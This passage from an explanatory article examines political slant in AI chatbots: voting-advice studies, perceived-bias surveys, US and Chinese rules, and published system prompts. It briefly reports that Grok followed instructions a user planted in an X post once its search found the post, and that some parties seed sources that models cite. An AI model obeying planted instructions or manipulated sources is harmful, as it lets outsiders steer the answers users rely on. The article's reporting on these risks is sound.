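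Grok drew partly on conservative sources, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). When Convovo turned search off and supplied the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. This suggests that Grok's recommendations depended on its search results, but Convovo changed the question as well as the search setting. A model also generates its own search queries, so Grok's use of conservative sources may itself reflect how xAI trained it.

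People outside the AI companies can influence these sources too. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models the views of imaginary voters before a Japanese election and asked which party to support. The voters' policy views changed the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while their demographic details changed them by 7 at most. Voting advice should depend on policy views in this way, but all five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning voters, even though other parties held identical positions on the relevant issues. The researchers traced this to the party's website and newspaper, which are free to read. The models cited both heavily and often treated the newspaper as independent journalism.

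The Communists may simply have wanted readers, but other parties can now copy them on purpose. Cruder methods have also worked. In February 2025, a user planted instructions in a post on X, and Grok followed them when its search found the post.

### Slant and error

In the largest study of how Americans perceive slant in AI models, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and two Stanford researchers who also worked on the Japanese study, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 people rate the answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies.

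OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, four times as much as Google's. xAI's came second, before the changes of July 2025. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people rated the answers as less biased and of higher quality. They even preferred neutral answers to ones that matched their own party, Hall says in Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*

An answer can seem slanted and still be correct. Experts agree that vaccines don't cause autism, but someone who distrusts health officials might ask whether they do and think that "no" is a biased answer and "experts are divided" is a fair one. Hall accepts this limitation and says that some matters of fact or principle may have to outweigh people's perceptions. A company that trained its assistant only to seem neutral could make it less accurate.

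Schaul's test for *The Washington Post* used the same kind of questions but had a reporter classify the arguments. The 30-word limit on each answer left little room for two sides, and Anthropic objected that most people do not use Claude this way. But Gemini presented both sides in nearly all its answers, so the limit cannot fully explain why Claude did so in only 57%. Presenting both sides is also a political choice when one of them has little support. Gemini, for example, was the only model to offer an argument for conquering other countries for their resources.

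The company Forum AI's test, which found factual errors in nearly 36% of chatbots' election answers, also gives a rough idea of how often slant occurs without factual error. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. If all the accuracy failures were factual errors, about 54% of the answers failed only because of bias or sources, and a fact-checker could have passed them. The 90% failure rate may also mean that the standard was very strict.

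In Copenhagen, Brandl and her colleagues tested chatbots' voting advice against a better standard than perception. They built imaginary voters from real candidates' answers to a quiz, so a good adviser should usually have recommended the candidate's own party. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance far too often, and some never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. The favoured parties come from the left, the centre and the right, so a general lean to the left can't explain the pattern. A model that scored near the centre on every political test could still give a Danish Conservative bad advice.

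Slant can also change over time without anybody intending it. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) describes how Sarah Cen and colleagues at MIT asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost every day from July to November 2024. Kulp (2025) reports in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* that after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the models associated Biden less with almost every adjective except "incompetent", and Trump more with "competent" and "trustworthy". The news may have caused these shifts, but the researchers could not rule out other explanations. There is no answer key for whether a politician is trustworthy, so nobody could count these changes in slant as errors.

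These models, like those in the sycophancy tests, changed their answers to varying degrees when a user said something like "I am a Democrat". Cen suggests that assistants start with a fairly generic answer to a political question and adapt it only as the conversation goes on.

### What governments require

Governments can influence the answers as customers or as regulators. In July 2025, Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards for truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". Brookings notes that the order's list of ideological biases includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. The government has therefore decided in advance which side of some disputes is neutral.

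The order lets companies meet part of the requirement by disclosing their system prompts and evaluations. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. The order does not cover what companies sell to the public, but a company that wants federal contracts might find it cheaper to change the model it sells to everyone than to maintain a separate one for the government.

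There is little sign of this so far. Brookings found in late 2025 that Grok was the only mainstream chatbot to have moved noticeably to the right, and most models in the *Washington Post* test of June 2026 still leaned left. On 1 December 2026, Vice President JD Vance was still accusing the makers of nearly every major model of building progressive, secular views into their answers (Webindia123, *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views*, 2026). Molloy's hostile reply, *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* (2026), objects that Musk is the only owner who has been caught building political views into a model's answers.

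The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has also warned that companies might be tempted to distort their models' answers for ideological reasons. The New Republic points out that the agency's only example concerned a 2023 paper by one Anthropic employee, while xAI appeared only in a footnote about advertising. The agency also said that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. That figure comes from Anthropic's research, which did not count checks made outside Claude. If officials can choose which companies to pursue for slant, they can use a rule against slant to impose their own.

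China regulates the answers directly. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Companies whose services could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but at most 5% of a set of permitted ones, so a company can't comply by making its model avoid politics altogether.

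Tests of left-right political bias would mostly miss the effect of these rules. In the *Washington Post* test, DeepSeek's model argued against the death penalty, which China uses. When Kelsey Piper of The Argument put the same 15 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek in several languages, all three tended to express liberal, secular values. To detect Chinese state influence, a researcher would have to ask about subjects such as Taiwan or the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

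### Published instructions and outside tests

Publishing system prompts takes little effort and lets outsiders spot a change like the one of 4 July 2025, but only if the published text is the one in use. Willison recommended that xAI's public copy update automatically whenever the company changed the real prompt, because copying it by hand had evidently failed. The problem may persist. In October 2026, Convovo found that some of its requests to Grok contained extra instructions that the user could not see. Even a complete system prompt would reveal nothing about training data or post-training.

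Tests of the answers can detect slant from any of the four sources. In one such test, which Anthropic uses, researchers ask a model to argue each side of an issue, then compare the two replies for quality, openness to counterarguments and willingness to help. This would catch a model that wrote a full essay for one party and a cursory paragraph for the other, but not one that helped both sides equally well and left the same inconvenient facts out of both replies.

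Who runs the test also matters. OpenAI built its own evaluation from 500 prompts. Brookings complains that outsiders can't reproduce it and wants a shared standard that third parties can apply. Cen's co-author Chara Podimata wants researchers to repeat the MIT survey at every American election. Frequent testing is important because a single test would probably have missed the 16 hours when Grok's old instructions were live.

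Anthropic also has a written policy on users' independence. In its constitution of January 2026, which it uses to train Claude, the company asks the model to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage people to think for themselves instead of relying on it. Anthropic gives homogenisation as a reason, since Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards one view could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Critics can hold the company to this policy, but the company can also rewrite it. Five months after the constitution came out, Claude Opus 4.8 still gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers to *The Washington Post*.

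### An assistant for each party

If people can't trust any company to be neutral, they could choose among several assistants with different politics. Hall sees the appeal, since no single company would dictate values to everyone. But he asks whether it is good for people to choose an AI that tells them only what they already believe.

The effect of having more than one assistant depends on how people choose between them. Suppose two assistants each get 80% of disputed factual questions right and make unrelated mistakes. Both are wrong on only 4% of questions, whereas if everyone used the same assistant, everyone would get a wrong answer on 20%. The two assistants give different answers on 32%. If people choose an assistant at random, each party includes people with each answer to those questions, so a Democrat with the wrong answer can hear the right one from another Democrat. If all Democrats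 choose one assistant and all Republicans the other, the country has as much variety as before, but all the disagreement on those questions is between the parties.

Convovo's results show how far apart two such assistants could be. Republicans already tend to ask Grok on X, while Democrats tend to ask Perplexity. However, attempts to build a conservative assistant have had mixed results. Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab, gave conservative answers to nearly all of Brookings' quiz questions, but it answered 42.5% of them inconsistently and sometimes garbled its words. In the *Washington Post* test, where it wrote its own answers instead of choosing from a list, it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

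Truth Search, from Trump's social network Truth Social, runs on Perplexity. It cited only a handful of conservative outlets, often on unrelated subjects, and still scored left of centre on both quizzes. If its users and Perplexity's get much the same answers under different brands, they have less variety than they think, but they may also disagree less.

People's preference for neutral answers gives companies a reason not to build partisan assistants. But participants in that study rated single answers to set questions, and the preference may weaken when people choose a brand they associate with their own side. For now, most Americans who use chatbots have not sorted themselves into different ones by party. ChatGPT has far more American users than Grok, so a quiet change to ChatGPT by OpenAI would affect many more Americans than anything Musk does to Grok.
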